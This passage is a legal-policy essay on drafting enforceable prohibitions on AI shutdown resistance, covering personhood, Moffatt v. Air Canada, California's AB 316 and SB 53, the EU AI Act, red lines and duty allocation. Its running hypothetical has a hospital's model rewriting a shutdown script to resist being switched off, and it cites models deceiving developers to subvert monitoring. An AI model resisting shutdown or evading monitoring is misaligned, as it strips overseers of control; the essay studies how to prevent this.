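# Binding developers and deployers to prohibitions on what AI systems do

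## Why a rule about a model's conduct needs a legal person to bind

"The model shall not resist shutdown" is a conduct prohibition, a rule about what an AI system must not do. Shutdown resistance occurs when a system acts to prevent or delay being switched off by someone entitled to switch it off. Researchers have seen models do this in tests, and companies already publish rules against it for their own models. Such a rule is hard to turn into law because it applies to a model, and a model has no legal duties. If a model that manages a hospital's servers rewrites a script so that the operator's shutdown command fails, it is unclear who has broken the rule, whom a regulator can fine, and whom a court can order to comply.

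### Persons, duties and sanctions

A legal person is a human being or organisation that can bear legal duties and that others can sue or penalise. Companies are legal persons, and so are most public bodies. The addressee of a rule is the person it binds, the duty is what that person must do or avoid, and the sanction is what the person faces for a breach. In an ordinary prohibition, such as "no person shall discharge waste into the river", the grammatical subject is also the addressee, so drafters seldom need to distinguish the two. "The model shall not resist shutdown" has no addressee, because its grammatical subject, the model, is not a legal person.

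*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), a law review article, describes the traditional position that modern legal systems ultimately direct all their commands at human beings, then proposes a change. Even a duty on a company works through the people who act for it. Animals can act destructively, but they cannot violate the law, and a New York appeals court wrote in 2014 that chimpanzees can neither bear legal duties nor be held legally accountable for what they do. Laws that protect an animal or a river do so by placing duties on people.

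The consequences of a breach depend on the branch of law. In a civil case, which is usually between private parties, someone who has been harmed sues, proves the case on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), and obtains compensation or a court order. A regulator can often fine a company for breaking a rule even if nobody was harmed. In a criminal case, the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, a guilty state of mind, and a human offender may go to prison. The choice of branch matters a good deal for shutdown resistance. If the hospital's model resists shutdown for ten minutes and nothing else goes wrong, probably nobody has a loss worth suing over, so only a regulator or a prosecutor could act on the breach.

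None of these sanctions can be enforced against the model itself. It owns nothing a court could seize, and an order to stop has to go to someone who can retrain it, reconfigure it or shut it down.

### Rules written to models

A company can nonetheless get results by writing a rule to a model because, unlike a legislature, it trains the model. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a "constitution" for them in 2023. One of its principles, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, is to choose the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". The principle is worded as a comparison because, during training, a model uses it to pick the better of several candidate responses. The developer then trains Claude towards responses of the preferred kind. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, included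 a rule that models must comply with applicable laws. O'Keefe and colleagues add that it is unclear how well either company's deployed systems comply with the law.

Microsoft's draft is closer to the example. Microsoft AI's 37-page *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) applies to its in-house MAI models and opened to public consultation on 14 September 2026, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists its red lines, which neither users nor operators can override. One forbids models from resisting correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. Any secondary system to which a model delegates work must also honour shutdown instructions. Under the code, a model that breaks the rules to finish a task has failed. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft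 AI, said in an interview carried by BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) that the code is "going to be used to train the models that we build". Microsoft plans to revise the draft after the six-week consultation and use it in developing models from 2027.

Microsoft's draft code states the prohibition almost word for word, with the model as its subject. If training fails to make the model accept shutdown, Microsoft decides whether to retrain the model, withdraw it or rewrite the code. The code alone gives outsiders no legal claim and authorities no power to fine. A company that advertised such a code and ignored it might face a complaint that it had misled its customers, but the duty it broke would come from the law on deceptive practices. The draft also rejects legal personhood for AI, which leaves Microsoft as the obvious party to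 answer for an MAI model that will not switch off.

A code like Microsoft's and a legal rule do different jobs, and a drafter needs both. A developer with a legal duty to prevent shutdown resistance would very likely write such a code and train its model on it. The legal duty adds a reason to keep the rule when it becomes expensive and a consequence for breaking it that the company does not choose for itself, both of which the code lacks.

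### "The AI did it"

If the law can only bind persons, a company might argue that the model is the real wrongdoer. Air Canada made the best-known attempt in a dispute over an airline ticket. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Another page of the site ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt flew, applied, and got no refund.

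In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it did not have to answer for what its "agents, servants, or representatives" told customers, and it counted the chatbot among them. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this a remarkable submission because it in effect treated the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". News reports later attributed that phrase to the airline, but it was Rivers's description of an argument the airline never explained. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

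*Moffatt* is a useful illustration but a weak precedent. It is not a court decision, as Business Law Today concedes. Moffatt represented himself, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of system the chatbot was. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show, among other things, that the airline owed him a duty of care and had made the statement carelessly. Rivers had no evidence about how anyone had built or checked the chatbot, but found a lack of reasonable care based on the wrong answer and the airline's failure to explain why customers should double-check it. That reasoning is easy to accept when a company publishes two contradictory statements about its own fares, but it would be much harder to accept if the complaint were that a model had done something its developer had tried to train out of it. A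 commentary on Barry Sookman's law blog, also titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), seems about right in calling the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

The California Legislature gave the same answer in *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and has been in force since January 2026. The section bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". It defines artificial intelligence broadly, as a machine-based system with any degree of autonomy that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

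A second provision limits the first by letting defendants present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and evidence about the comparative fault of others. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, reports that the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the bill, fearing that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence that bore on causation, foreseeability or other parties' fault. The enacted text answers this objection by preserving evidence on those points.

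This statute may change less than it appears to. The committee knew of no defendant who had won with the defence that the bill abolishes, and it stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that the bill does not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

Suppose the failed shutdown in the hospital example let a fault spread and destroyed patient records, and the hospital sues the developer in California. AB 316 bars the developer from arguing that the model acted on its own, but the hospital still has to identify a duty that the developer broke, and AB 316 doesn't create one. The hospital would probably rely on the state's general rule, section 1714(a), which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". It must then show what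 ordinary care required of a developer, that this developer fell short of it, and that the shortfall caused the loss. The developer can answer that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the model's conduct, or that the hospital's own contractor had disabled a safeguard. The first answer is uncomfortably close to the defence that AB 316 bars, but it is still available.

AB 316 removes one defence but creates no duty and sets no standard of care. It applies only where a plaintiff alleges harm, so it does not cover the ten-minute holdout that hurt nobody. A legislature that wants to prohibit shutdown resistance has to write that duty separately.

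### Could the model bear the duty itself?

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out computer-based tasks as competently as human experts, without making them legal persons. They call an entity with this status a "legal actor". Legal persons can have both rights and duties, but one doesn't require the other. Young children and comatose patients have legal protection with few or no duties, so in principle something could have duties and no rights. They acknowledge that enslaved people were once treated this way, and they reject that as a model. To the objection that an AI system is only a tool, they reply that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so.

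*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a hypothetical founder who staffs a company with AI agents, gives them initial instructions and then leaves them without oversight. The agents can do things that would be crimes or civil wrongs if a human did them, but they are not legal persons, and holding the founder liable for their autonomous acts may be difficult. Human employees would each have had legal duties of their own. O'Keefe and colleagues think it unjust that those duties should disappear when software replaces the employees.

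The proposal would require courts to treat an agent's acts as its own and legislatures to decide which duties it bears. Many legal duties depend on intention or knowledge, so courts would also need a way to find these, or some equivalent, in a machine. Under the proposal, they could look at function, since an intention is largely a disposition to take actions that further some end and avoid actions that frustrate it. Somebody would have to develop tests of whether an agent is "law following", and in high-stakes settings, above all government, an agent would have to pass them before deployment. Somebody would also have to decide which thing bears the duty, since one set of trained weights can run as thousands of copies at once.

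The proposal has a further gap for shutdown resistance because it starts from laws that already bind humans, and no human has a legal duty to let others switch them off. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the more general problem that laws written for people may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when people take them but harmful when advanced AI systems do. A perfectly law-following agent would accept shutdown only if some law required it to, so a legislature would still have to prohibit resisting shutdown.

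If a model breached a rule, no one could collect a judgment against it. A legislature could require a fund or an insurance policy for each agent, but a developer or deployer would have to pay for it. Switching the model off would affect it directly, but that penalty is rather circular when the breach was refusing to be switched off, and the order would have to go to whoever controls the hardware. The committee analysis of AB 316 quotes a related warning from the legal scholar Michael Duffy that legal personality for AI could let those who profited from it escape liability for the harm.

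O'Keefe and colleagues do not really dispute this. They deny that duties on agents would take responsibility away from developers and users, and every sanction they discuss falls on a human being, a company or a government. They also point out that sanctions after the fact work poorly against a company that is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court awards. A reply to their proposal should therefore be that the law needs a legal person with assets, because a shell company with a rented server is a legal person too. The idea is still developing, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes law-following AI primarily as a technology, and only a "plausibly desirable" one. For now, it is probably best treated as a goal for developers, who would bear the duty to build towards it.

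### How much to ask of the person

Naming the person a rule binds leaves open what that person must achieve, and the burden can vary widely. One sample rule in *Law-Following AI* requires developers to take reasonable care that an agent is law-following, another makes deployers strictly liable if it is not, and a third applies only to people who knowingly use an agent that is not.

The differences would matter less if a developer could program an AI system to obey. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique of the proposal, objects that advanced AI systems are not code in the conventional sense and that nobody can reduce their behaviour to deterministic rules. A developer can train a model to accept shutdown, test it thoroughly, and still release one that resists in a situation nobody tested. Emergent conduct is behaviour that results from training but that nobody specified or intended.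 A law has to specify who bears the risk of it.

Under a strict standard, the person is responsible for the result no matter how much care they took. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, has proposed a bill with this standard. Under a fault-based standard, the person is responsible only if they were careless or reckless, or if they knew of or intended the model's conduct. Under a best-efforts standard, the person must take specified or state-of-the-art measures, and complies by doing so even if the model still resists shutdown.

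## Rewriting the prohibition as a duty on a person

None of these standards can apply to a prohibition whose grammatical subject is the model. The drafter must first rewrite it as a duty on a person, which means deciding whom the duty binds, what act that person must do or avoid, how the act relates to the model's conduct, and when the person is in breach.

### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

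"The model shall not resist shutdown" has the grammar of an order, but it works more like a description of a good model. In *On Norms In General*, the opening chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguishes norms about what someone ought to do (*Tunsollen* in German) from norms about how something ought to be (*Seinsollen*). People say that a watchman ought to be alert, and that a watch or a hammer ought to have certain properties. Von Wright leaves open whether the remark about the hammer is a norm or only a statement of what a hammer needs to be useful, but it is not an order to the hammer in either case.

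Von Wright classes the laws of the state as "prescriptions", which an authority gives to an agent and backs with a sanction. A later chapter, *The Analysis of Norms*, breaks a prescription into six components: its character (ought, may or must not), its content, the condition under which it applies, the authority that issues it, the subject (the addressee), and the occasion. The shutdown rule as it stands lacks a subject.

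Von Wright gives the example of a captain with an overloaded boat who tells the passengers, "Someone ought to leave the boat." No particular passenger has been ordered to go, so no particular passenger disobeys by staying. The captain is either thinking aloud about what the captain must arrange or ordering the passengers as a group to make sure that one of them leaves. A statute providing that "AI systems must accept shutdown" would likewise place no particular duty on the developer, the cloud host or the hospital.

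The usual repair is the phrase "see to it that", which has a branch of logic to itself. Logicians write [i]φ for "agent i sees to it that φ", where φ is some state of affairs. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, also read it as "agent i chooses to ensure φ". Let φ be "the model halts when an authorised person orders it to", and let d be the developer. There are then three things a drafter might mean:

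- It ought to be that φ.
- It ought to be the case for d that φ.
- d ought to see to it that φ.

Only the last version requires the developer to bring about the halt. The middle version makes the developer responsible for the halt, but someone else could carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* notes that some obligations can be met this way. For example, if the hospital's technician halts the model by pulling out the power cable, a developer whose duty was only that the model halt has complied. A drafter who wants the developer to do something has to name the act.

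The developer must also be able to perform the act. Van Berkel and Lyon formalise ten versions of the principle that "ought" implies "can". One version, ⊗ᵢφ → ◇[i]φ, requires that if φ ought to be the case for i, then i has an available choice that guarantees φ. A developer that releases a large model probably has no choice that guarantees the model will never resist shutdown, because nobody knows how to train a model that way. The developer can guarantee a different result, "no model that I have released resists shutdown", by releasing nothing. Legislatures rely on this option whenever they ban a product that they don't trust manufacturers to make safe.

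Van Berkel and Lyon do not say which version is right, and courts sometimes hold people liable for things they could not have prevented. Their distinctions still help in checking a draft. If the addressee can comply only by abandoning the activity, the drafter should at least know and intend this.

The moment of breach depends on whether a duty is to achieve something or to maintain it. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, separates obligations to achieve a state of affairs before a deadline from obligations to maintain one until a deadline. "Fit a tested stop mechanism before release" is the first kind, and a developer who hasn't done it is in breach on release day. "Keep the model stoppable for as long as customers use it" is the second kind, and the developer is in breach at the first lapse, perhaps years later. Drafters must also decide whether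 a rule covers only the end state or also what happens on the way to it. The hospital's model resisted shutdown for ten minutes and then stopped, which would not be a breach under a rule that covered only the end state, so a shutdown rule needs a time limit.

The four decisions could produce this rule: "A developer shall not supply a model that, when an authorised person orders it to shut down, acts to prevent the shutdown or to delay it by more than 30 seconds." The rule binds the developer and prohibits the act of supplying. The clause beginning "that" links this act to the model's conduct, and the developer breaches the rule when it supplies the model. A drafter could have made each decision differently. Existing laws and proposals mostly use one of four forms.

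### A requirement on the system and a duty to ensure it

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes the system the subject of its requirements and places the duty to meet them on a person in a separate article. Articles 8 to 15 set requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in regulated products. These requirements include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 16(a) then requires providers to "ensure that their high-risk AI systems are compliant" with them. A provider is the person or organisation that develops a system, or commissions one, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. In von Wright's terms, Articles 8 to 15 describe how a system ought to be, and Article 16(a) requires the provider to make it that way.

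Article 14, on human oversight, is the closest of these to a shutdown rule. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", interrupt it with a stop button or something similar and bring it to a halt in a safe state. This concerns what people can do to the system. Article 14 contains no express rule about what the system may do in response, so the hospital model's developer could argue that it supplied a working button and that the model later wrote its way round it. A regulator would reply that Article 14(1) requires effective oversight for as long as the system is in use, and that a button the model can disable hardly provides it. The regulator probably has the better of that argument, but a drafter worried about shutdown resistance would do well to settle it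 in the text:

> A high-risk AI system shall halt in a safe state within 30 seconds of a shutdown command from an authorised person, and shall not act to prevent or delay the halt. Providers shall ensure that their high-risk AI systems comply with this requirement.

The rule does not make entirely clear when a provider breaks it. If the requirement describes a property of the system, the provider is in breach from the day it markets a model disposed to resist, and the first incident only reveals the breach. A regulator could then act on test results alone. If the requirement describes events, there is no breach until the model resists, and then perhaps a new one each time. The first reading fits the Act better, because Article 16 requires the provider to put the system through a conformity assessment before marketing it. A drafter who prefers that reading should still make it explicit, for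 instance by adding "from the time they place the system on the market".

The requirements would miss much shutdown resistance because they cover only high-risk systems, and the hospital's model may not be one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A system used solely for automation or service efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Even if a hospital's servers meet that exception, the system must still fall within one of the Act's high-risk categories to be covered. The regulation also postponed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 14 also leaves a gap, because the provider must build oversight measures into the system only "when technically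 feasible" and may instead identify measures for the deployer to carry out.

### A ban on marketing or using the system

Article 5 of the Act prohibits some systems altogether. According to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024), the ban generally covers three acts: placing the system on the market, putting it into service, and using it. One example is a system that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For police use of real-time biometric identification in public places, the Act bans only the use and leaves development alone. The EU's legislators returned to the three-act form in July 2026, when they banned systems that generate intimate images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material. Applied to shutdown, it gives:

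> No person shall place on the market, put into service or use an AI system that acts to prevent or delay its shutdown by an authorised person.

A company chooses whether to market a product, the date it does so is easy to prove, and it can always comply with a ban by not marketing the product. The regulator doesn't have to wait for an incident. But a ban on marketing "an AI system that acts to prevent" shutdown is hard to apply because of the words "that acts". An emotion-recognition product infers emotions whenever it runs, and the seller advertises this, whereas nobody sells shutdown resistance as a feature. If a model halts on 9,999 out of 10,000 shutdown commands and rewrites the shutdown script on the other one, it isn't obvious whether the ban covers it. On a literal reading it does, and the seller has been in breach since launch without being able to tell.

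The hospital's position would be even odder, because it would have broken the draft's ban on using a system that resists shutdown even though it was trying to switch the system off. The ban on use should probably apply only to a deployer who knows about the resistance and keeps using the system. The ban on marketing also needs a threshold, such as a rate of resistance under a specified test.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market or enters service. A ban in this form would therefore not cover a model that resisted its own developer's engineers during testing. The exemption is sensible for some prohibitions, because researchers have to be able to produce bad behaviour to study it. It is harder to defend for shutdown resistance, since a developer's unreleased models are often its most capable. The exemption might not apply if the developer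 was already using the model in its own business, because the Act's definition of putting into service includes supply for the provider's own use.

### No release without proof

Under either of these drafts, a regulator who wants to punish a company has to show that the system breaks the rule. Campaigners for AI "red lines" want to reverse that burden of proof. The best-known statement of the idea came from the March 2024 Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of scientists. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five lines, which concern self-replication and self-improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and deception. None of them mentions shutdown. Every line has an AI system as its subject, and the statement addresses developers only later, in a passage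 on testing that places the onus on them to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines.

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors, develops the approach further. It separates unacceptable uses of AI from unacceptable behaviours. A ban on a use limits what people do with AI, and the law can enforce it in the ordinary way, by punishing violations. A ban on a behaviour applies regardless of what anyone has asked for, so an AI agent must not spy through webcams even when that would help with a legitimate request. For behaviours, the paper favours design requirements before release as well as penalties afterwards. It suggests that certification might include a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The paper explicitly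 does not advocate enacting every line on its list. The list again does not include shutdown, though the paper mentions evasion of shutdown as a reason to forbid self-replication. In a statement on the website of US Senator Chuck Schumer, Russell likewise called for developers to bear the burden of demonstrating safety to regulators.

> No developer shall release a model until the regulator has accepted the developer's demonstration that the model will not act to prevent or delay shutdown by an authorised person.

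A developer breaks this rule by releasing a model before the regulator has accepted the demonstration, even if the model is perfectly obedient afterwards. If an approved model later rewrites the hospital's shutdown script, the developer has not broken the rule unless the developer misled the regulator. A legislature that wants to cover resistance after release needs another rule.

The draft above requires the developer to prove that the model *will not* resist shutdown, rather than that it *cannot*. Three of the five Beijing lines concern what a system is "able to" do, but that wording would be a poor choice for shutdown. A model with permission to edit files on the hospital's servers is able to edit the shutdown script, so requiring proof of inability would rule out most useful agents, including ones that would never touch the script. "Resist" needs a definition too. *AI governance through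 global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests marking out what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area. Presumably a model may warn the operator that a backup is still running but may not lie about having stopped. Asking the operator to confirm three times would be somewhere in between.

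The harder problem is deciding what counts as proof. The Beijing statement would accept "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", but these are very different demands. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent shutdown tests and sees no resistance. If the true rate of resistance were 1 in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But that holds only for situations like the ones it tested, and a model that receives 10,000 shutdown commands a day could still resist nearly ten of them. The OECD.AI post also argues that statistical error bounds are not enough, because people deliberately search for inputs that make safeguards fail.

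That post asks whether developers can prove that current systems based on large language models will not cross a given line, and answers "probably they cannot", but it still demands proof. Regulators require operators of nuclear plants to show extremely low failure probabilities before they start, whether or not the operator yet knows how to build such a plant. On this view, a developer who can't make the case should redesign the system. The argument is strong if the feared outcome is a permanent loss of human control, but weaker if it is a ten-minute delay on one hospital's servers. A legislature that adopts this form with a demanding standard of proof is, for now, voting for something close to a moratorium on language-model agents, and it should debate the rule as one.

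Few legislatures have taken this approach. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that governance in those jurisdictions is a poor match for the red-lines debate, including the demand for proof before a model reaches the market. According to the OECD.AI post, some Chinese rules come closer by requiring providers of generative AI to demonstrate that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics.

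### The model's conduct as a trigger for a report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, takes a much lighter approach. It requires developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The statute recognises four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
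- harm from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk, a term that covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

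This duty does not forbid the model's conduct or make the developer answer for it. Von Wright would call the duty a hypothetical norm, one that applies only if something else happens. His example is an order not to run if the dog barks. The dog does nothing unlawful by barking, and neither does the model by triggering the duty to report. The developer breaks the law by failing to report by the end of the fifteenth day.

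If the hospital's model resisted for ten minutes and hurt nobody, SB 53 would almost certainly not require a report. There was no death or injury, so it was not a reportable loss of control. Deception needs no injury, but the model interfered with the hospital's controls, and the statute refers to deceiving the developer and subverting the developer's own. Even a model that tricked its developer would have to reveal a materially increased risk of catastrophe. A model that fell below the computing threshold would escape whatever it did. A reporting duty aimed at shutdown would drop most of these conditions:

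> A developer that discovers its model has acted to prevent or delay shutdown by an authorised person shall report the incident to the regulator within 15 days.

No other form requires an act so completely within the developer's power. Filing a report satisfies even "ought implies control", the strictest of the versions that van Berkel and Lyon discuss, under which the person must be able both to fulfil the duty and to violate it. The law also doesn't need to specify how rare resistance must be before a developer may sell the model. The weakness is that the duty covers only what the developer "discovers", so developers have a reason not to look unless the law also requires monitoring, or requires deployers to pass on what they see. Still, my guess is that a legislature could enact this rule sooner than any of the others.

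Regulators would also learn from the reports how often models resist in practice, which they would need to know to set thresholds for a stricter rule.

### What "shall ensure" promises

The word "ensure" in Article 16(a) sounds like a guarantee. If it is one, a provider is responsible for every system that fails a requirement, however careful the provider was. Lawyers in many countries have argued over similar wording, and French law has the clearest vocabulary for the dispute.

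French courts distinguish an *obligation de résultat*, a duty to achieve an outcome, from an *obligation de moyens*, a duty to work properly towards it. A carrier owes its passenger safe arrival, whereas a doctor promises attentive care in line with medical knowledge, not a cure, as France's highest civil court held in *Mercier* in 1936. The distinction mostly affects what each side must prove. A passenger owed safe arrival need only show that they did not arrive safely, and the carrier escapes liability by proving an outside cause such as *force majeure*. A patient must prove that the doctor fell short of the care owed. In an intermediate category, courts sometimes presume fault and let the defendant disprove it.

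French judges decide which kind of duty a contract contains partly by looking at how far the outcome depends on chance. Under that test, the shutdown rule would contain both kinds. A provider could reasonably promise that cutting power to a server will work, because that is routine engineering. Whether a trained model ever tries to interfere depends much more on chance, so it looks more like the doctor's cure.

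The most detailed judicial account of "ensure" comes from the law of the sea. Companies that mine the deep seabed beyond national waters need a state to sponsor them, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives that state a "responsibility to ensure" that they follow the rules. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) explained this phrase in its 2011 advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*. The drafting problem was similar to the one here. The companies are not parties to the treaty, so it regulates their conduct by placing a duty on the states that have power over them.

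The Chamber held that the state need not achieve compliance "in each and every case" but must "deploy adequate means" and make its best possible efforts, which makes the duty one of conduct, or due diligence. It thought it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by a company under its jurisdiction, but equally unsatisfactory to treat private conduct as outside the state's responsibility. The Chamber found support in the French and Spanish texts, whose verbs *veiller à* and *velar* suggest watchfulness more plainly than "ensure" does. It added that the diligence required varies with scientific knowledge and is greater for riskier activities. In *Request for Advisory Opinion by SRFC*, the tribunal later took the same view of a state's duty to ensure that its fishing vessels obey the law. The University of Auckland's *International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea Advisory Opinion*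 also describes the obligation in the tribunal's 2024 climate opinion as one of conduct.

A provider would be relying on an imperfect analogy if it cited all this to argue that Article 16(a) requires only diligence. The seabed treaty expressly excuses a state from liability for damage if it has taken the necessary and appropriate measures, and the Chamber relied on that provision in working out what the state must do. Article 16(a) contains no such excuse. A mining company also has duties and assets of its own, so it remains answerable when the state has done its best. If diligence excused a provider, only the model would be left, and it has no duties or assets.

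EU law also has a clear example of "ensure" requiring a result. A directive on air quality required member states to "ensure" that fine particles and other pollutants did not exceed set limits. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found Bulgaria in breach because the measured levels were too high, despite its efforts to reduce them. But a strict reading of Article 16(a) might achieve less than it seems to, because the requirements it refers to are already flexible. Under Article 8, providers must take account of the state of the art, and Article 14 qualifies its requirements with the words "appropriate and proportionate", so the result a provider must achieve may be only a reasonable design.

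The 2026 amendments to the AI Act replaced "ensure" with "support" in Article 4, which concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge that staff need to use AI systems sensibly. The original text required providers and deployers to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of it. The new text requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". In the recitals, the European Union describes the old article simply as an obligation to "ensure" literacy, and gives the burden on smaller companies as a reason for softening it. The legislators evidently thought "ensure" was too demanding, even though the old wording had already limited the duty to best efforts.

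The legislators left "ensure" unchanged in Article 16(a). A regulator could argue that the EU disclaims a guarantee expressly when it wants to, and has not done so for high-risk systems. A provider could reply that the new sentence in Article 4 only made explicit what the old one already meant. The regulator's argument seems somewhat better, but a company should not need a court ruling to find out which is right.

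The verb alone does not determine whether the provider must guarantee the result or only take due care, and changing it to "see to it that" or "secure" would not help. A drafter who wants a guarantee can add: "A provider is in breach whenever its system resists an authorised shutdown, whatever precautions it took." A drafter who wants a duty of diligence can write: "A provider that has taken the measures in the Annex is not in breach merely because its system resists."

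## Choosing who bears the duty: developer, modifier, deployer or user

The drafts so far bind "a developer", "a provider" or "no person", with little argument for the choice. In the hospital example, a drafter could bind one or more of at least four parties. A developer trained the model, and a contractor fine-tuned it, which means training it a little further, on the hospital's maintenance procedures. The hospital deployed it, and a night-shift technician gave it the shutdown command.

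### Four tests

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed the best-known test, which puts liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the person who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes this as a plan to replace fault with simpler strict liability rules that minimise three kinds of cost. Primary costs are the injuries plus the precautions against them. Secondary costs depend on how widely the losses are spread, and tertiary costs are those of administering the system. Calabresi had strict liability in mind, but the test can help choose who bears the duty under any standard.

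Some invented figures show how it works. Suppose shutdown resistance costs each hospital that uses the model an average of $4,000 a year. The developer can spend $600,000 a year on training and testing that prevents 80% of these losses. Each hospital can spend $1,000 a year on a separate cut-off switch that the model cannot reach, which prevents 90%. If the two precautions work independently, the yearly cost of precautions and remaining losses together is:

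| Hospitals using the model | No precautions | Switches only | Developer's training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $2.0m | $0.7m | $1.0m | $1.14m |
| 5,000 | $20m | $7.0m | $4.6m | $6.0m |

The hospitals can prevent the harm most cheaply when there are 500 customers, but with 5,000 the developer can, because it pays for training only once regardless of the number of customers. Taking both precautions is wasteful in either case, which is a reason not to bind everyone by default. But if the average loss were $40,000, taking both would be cheapest in both rows. The case for binding more than one person therefore grows stronger with the severity of the harm a drafter fears.

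Nobody has real figures like these for shutdown resistance. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff offered a version of the test that needs fewer figures, which is to find the person best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. That person needs information as well as control, so a second test is who can observe the conduct. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see attempts to evade shutdown across all its customers, while one that has handed over a copy may see nothing.

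The other two tests are who profits and who can pay. Profit is the weakest of the four, since the hospital gains from the model too. It matters mainly because whoever profits from sales decides how widely to sell, and a company that bears none of the losses will sell too widely. Ability to pay matters a great deal, because a fine doesn't deter a company that has no assets. A rich company can also buy insurance and spread the cost over its customers, which reduces Calabresi's secondary costs.

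For shutdown resistance, the tests give different answers for different precautions. The developer controls training and can run thousands of shutdown tests before release. The hospital controls the model's permissions and the off switch, and could keep the shutdown script on a machine to which the model has no access. The contractor may undo the developer's work without meaning to, for instance by rewarding the model for finishing maintenance jobs whatever gets in the way. The technician will probably notice the resistance first but can do little except report it. This suggests a divided duty:

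> (1) A developer shall train and test its model so that the model accepts shutdown by an authorised person. (2) A person who modifies a model shall repeat those tests before anyone uses the modified version. (3) A deployer shall keep a means of shutting the model down that the model has no permission to alter.

This draft places no duty on users. A rule for users should probably cover only those who deliberately instruct a model to resist or who disable the switch.

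### How existing laws divide the duty

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role, and most duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the definition of a deployer as a person or public body "using an AI system under its authority", other than for personal, non-professional activity. The hospital is therefore a deployer, and a technician acting on its behalf is not a separate one.

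Roles can change hands. Under the current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing one of three things:

- putting their own name or trademark on it
- making a "substantial modification" to it, after which it is still high-risk
- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

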